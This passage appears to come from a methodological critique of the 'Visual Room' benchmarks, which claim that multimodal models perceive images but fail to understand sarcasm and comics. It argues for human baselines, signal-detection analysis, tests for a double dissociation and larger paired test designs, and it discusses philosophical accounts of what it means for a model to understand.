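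Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the errors as strong empirical support for their hypothesis. They also count some successes as support, but the results can't test the hypothesis if right and wrong answers both confirm it. Three of their models judged sarcasm correctly more often than they described the images correctly. They call this "a confirmation of our core hypothesis", arguing that the models must have used superficial cues. But random guessing would score 50% on the sarcasm question and almost nothing on a 100-word description, so a weak model would show this pattern anyway.

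Li and colleagues write that their benchmark turns "Seeing ≠ Understanding" into a testable hypothesis. It does make a more modest claim testable, that models are worse at working out what people mean than at reporting what is visible, because they lack an ability that people have. A gap in scores can support this claim, provided the gap would be unlikely in a model that had the ability.

### What people would score

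Neither Visual Room paper reports human scores on the same questions. People with good eyesight would also lose points on sarcasm, for instance by missing a reference or taking a deadpan joke seriously. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

People also find some kinds of cognition harder than others. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, they scored about five points lower on the social questions than on the rest, half as large a drop as the models had.

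One figure in Li and colleagues' paper hints at what a human baseline might be. Their annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Since kappa removes the agreement expected by chance, the raw agreement is

raw agreement = κ + (1 − κ) × chance agreement

If the questions had four equally common answers, chance agreement would be 25% and raw agreement about 80%. A person marked against a colleague's answers would then score about 80%, so the models' cognition average of 71.1% would be about 9 points below a person's score, rather than the 29 points that separate it from a perfect score. This estimate is very rough because Li and colleagues don't specify which labels the kappa covers. Another reviewer also checked the questions afterwards, so people might do better on the final version.

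With human scores, researchers could calculate how much larger the gap is for models than for people:

excess gap = (P_model − C_model) − (P_people − C_people)

If people scored 95% on perception (P) and 87% on cognition (C), the excess gap in *Visual Room 2.0* would be zero. If they scored 95% on both, it would be the full 8 points.

The human scores also have to come from real people under realistic conditions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", a bias in which researchers score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Calling a model's 88.6% on sarcasm a failure of understanding shows this bias, because it implies that a system that understands would score 100%. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) sets out how to measure human performance for such comparisons.

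### What a model knows and what it shows

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies an old distinction from linguistics and psychology to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Fluent English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed", but this doesn't mean that they don't know the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. In experiments, though, they stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at a supported one, so they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall and lack only the motor control to act on that expectation.

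A model's habits in choosing between answers can hide competence in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' accuracies and F1 scores can be combined to estimate how many of the 471 sarcastic images each model missed and how many of the 453 others it called sarcastic. From these rates, a standard calculation from psychology, signal detection, estimates how well the model tells the two groups apart, regardless of how readily it answers "sarcastic":

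d′ = z(share of sarcastic posts caught) − z(share of other posts called sarcastic)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The last column of the table gives the accuracy a model with the same d′ would reach if it favoured neither answer.

| Model | Sarcastic posts missed | Other posts called sarcastic | Accuracy | Accuracy without a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 37 | 96 | 85.6% | 87% |
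| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 75 | 85.4% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 90 | 82.0% | 82% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 114 | 58 | 81.3% | 82% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 37 | 153 | 79.5% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 298 | 24 | 65.2% | 74% |

DeepSeek-VL rarely called anything sarcastic, which lowered its accuracy by about nine points. It was still the worst at telling sarcastic from non-sarcastic examples, but by less than its accuracy suggests. For the other models, a bias toward one answer explains little of the shortfall, so the remaining errors need another explanation.

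Most of GPT-4V's errors were also posts without a sarcasm label that it called sarcastic. These made up about 96 of its 133 errors, and even among the images it had described correctly, they made up at least about 70 of its 95 errors. Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4V often gives superficial or literal answers instead of grasping ironic intentions, but a model that reads everything literally wouldn't make these errors.

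The labels may be partly to blame. Zhang and colleagues classified 31.6% of the sarcastic posts as situational irony and 17.0% as dramatic irony, which usually come from events rather than remarks. A fire station burning down, for example, is ironic but not sarcastic. A model that uses "sarcastic" broadly enough to do well on such posts will probably also apply it to some of the playful captions in r/cute.

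The way a model has to answer can also hide what it knows. Li and colleagues' "watch problem" is that models can name a wristwatch and describe its strap but consistently fail to generate a picture of a watch showing exactly six o'clock. They see this as a sign that models don't grasp how the parts of a watch represent time, but drawing is a separate skill. Watches in advertisements usually show about ten past ten, so an image generator may reproduce that position even if the language model can tell the time. Asking the model to choose between pictures of watches would be a fairer test.

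Firestone proposes three ways to make such comparisons fair. Researchers can give machines human limitations, give people the machines' limitations, or adapt the task to each. In one study, image classifiers had given patches of visual noise seemingly absurd labels such as "crossword puzzle", but they could answer only from a fixed list. When people had to choose from similar labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance. For the sarcasm test, the second approach would mean showing people only the image and caption, without the name of the community or the comments below the post, and making them answer yes or no.

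The distinction could become an excuse for any failure, since a hidden limitation is always conceivable. Firestone suggests removing the plausible limitations and seeing whether the failure persists. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in case his vocal tract was preventing him from speaking. He learned some signs but no grammar, so a lack of competence is the better explanation. Similarly, nine image classifiers remained at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training on the task. People find the task trivial, it had only two possible answers, and the researchers had ruled out poor visual acuity. Those networks are now old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.

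### One ability or two?

Li and colleagues also conclude that perception and cognition are "functionally independent". Psychologists ask for a particular kind of evidence before they separate two abilities, because a difference in difficulty can look like a difference in kind. Suppose that models have only one ability, θ, and that the chance of a right answer on a question of difficulty d is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

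A model with ability θ = 1.33 gets 79% of questions right if their difficulty is d = 0 and 71% if it is d = 0.43. These are almost exactly the average perception and cognition scores in *Visual Room 2.0*. The 8-point gap could therefore arise because the cognition questions are slightly harder, even if a single ability determines both scores.

A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one ability is merely harder than the other. Some people with brain damage speak haltingly but understand most of what they hear, while others speak fluently but understand little. If speaking were merely harder than understanding, only the first pattern would occur. Because both occur, the two abilities must be at least partly separate.

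In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5 VL-7B come closest to a double dissociation. They scored about the same on perception (80.3% and 80.9%), but GPT-5 scored 11 points higher on cognition, which the single-ability formula can't easily explain. For a double dissociation, Qwen would also have to be clearly better at perception. It scored higher than GPT-5 on the written descriptions (74.25% to 69%), but with 350 descriptions per model, the difference could be due to chance.

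Two separate studies of Qwen3-VL offer better evidence. On BLINK's jigsaw task, the 4B version scored 22 points higher than the 32B version, while cognition scores on the Reddit posts rose steadily with model size. So a smaller model can be better than a larger one at a visual task and worse at interpreting posts. This supports the view that the two abilities are partly separate, at least for one kind of visual skill. It doesn't show that either is missing, because a model with a lower score may still have some of the ability.

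### What counts as understanding

Researchers were already debating this about language models before the Visual Room papers appeared. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed, and 49% disagreed, that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Sceptics argue that such a model learns which words go together but not what they refer to, so it can use "tickle" correctly without ever having felt one.

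Mitchell and Krakauer mainly warn that a high score may not show understanding. The language model BERT came close to human performance on a test that involved picking the statement that fits an argument. Other researchers then found that words like "not" often gave away the right answer. When they removed these cues from the test, BERT fell to about the level of random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer therefore doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in a model, which may have learned correlations that no person would notice. But they leave open whether a system that uses enormous numbers of correlations to do everything understanding allows is taking a shortcut or has a different form of understanding.

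In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the question behind the robot reply, namely what makes a model's internal vectors refer to things in the world. They answer that the vectors need a suitable causal history, which they think training on human feedback can provide. They argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for such reference. Learning which pictures and captions occur together gives a model more correlations, but these alone may not connect its vectors to the things in the pictures. The paper also stresses that such a connection wouldn't by itself amount to understanding.

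Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in a model's internal workings. They distinguish three kinds: having a concept, connecting concepts into facts, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. Their main example of a concept is a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is involved. The pattern also affects the output. When researchers at Anthropic fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a probe that detects information, but having a concept of a bridge falls far short of working out what someone means by a post.

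Beckmann and Queloz also find that shallow mechanisms, such as recalling memorised text, exist alongside deeper ones in the same model. Benchmarks are therefore poorly suited to testing whether a model understands, because it could understand one post and get the next right or wrong by association.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take the pragmatic view that people attribute understanding to one another because it helps them predict what others will do. On this view, scores matter a great deal, because if a model reads one sarcastic post correctly but fails when a word changes, assuming that it understands is a poor way to predict what it will do. Scores don't matter for Searle, who later tied understanding closely to consciousness, which a question about a Reddit post can't detect. Much of the disagreement over the gap is therefore about what people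 mean by "understand".

### The best case for the gap

The strongest evidence in the Visual Room papers comes from individual failures rather than averages. In one of Li and colleagues' comics, GPT-5 correctly reported which of two characters shed tears, and in which frames, but missed what the other character's suicide attempt meant. An overlooked detail doesn't easily explain this failure. In the first study, adding written descriptions of the images didn't help the better models, which suggests that poor image recognition wasn't their main problem.

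Zhang and colleagues' three edited posts are an even better test, because a model that infers meaning should respond to them differently from one that relies on familiar associations. Both can recognise an ordinary joke about a crashed laptop, but when a changed word in the caption removes the joke, the model that relies on associations should still see one. GPT-4V failed on all three posts. If a model that infers meaning failed on 10% of such edits and one that relies on associations failed on 90%, three failures in a row would be 729 times as likely from the second model (0.9³ / 0.1³).

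That calculation assumes that the three posts are a random sample, but the researchers don't report how they chose them. If they tried many edits and printed only the ones that fooled the models, they would have found three failures with either kind of model, and the ratio would be close to 1. People also miss small changes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. The failures are what we would expect from shallow processing, but the evidence is anecdotal, and a model that processes one post shallowly may not do so with the next.

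### A test that could support the conclusion

A better test would use several hundred pairs of original and edited posts and give credit only when a model judges both versions correctly, so guessing by coin toss would score 25%. The people who label the posts shouldn't have seen the edits being made.

Each pair would also need a perception question about the detail that changed, such as the wording of the laptop's caption. A model that answers this question wrongly has missed the detail. If it answers correctly but still misjudges both versions in the same way, it has probably failed to use the detail or to work out what it implies.

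Researchers can use people's scores to match the difficulty of perception and cognition questions. If ordinary volunteers, working under the same conditions as the models, get about 90% on both, a difference in difficulty can't explain a gap that appears only in models. The volunteers shouldn't be the people who wrote the questions, and their answers should count even when they disagree with the label. If many of them disagree with it, the label is probably wrong.

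The researchers would also run both kinds of question without the images and report the text-only baselines separately. The baseline on cognition would show how much of the score comes from the text rather than the images, and a high one wouldn't be a flaw.

Li and colleagues tested each question three times and reported the average. That average would be the same for a model that gets two thirds of the questions right every time and one that gets every question right two times out of three. The first model lacks something it needs for particular questions. The second can answer all of them, but not reliably, which is closer to a limit on performance than on competence. Rewording the questions, using more than one answer format and reporting the result of every attempt would distinguish these cases.

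Finally, the test would have to be large, because the excess gap combines the errors of four scores. If all four are around 80% and each comes from 400 separate questions, the margin of error on the excess gap is about 8 points, as large as the gap that *Visual Room 2.0* reported. Cutting it to 4 points would take about 1,600 questions for each score, although using the same posts for people and models would reduce that number somewhat.
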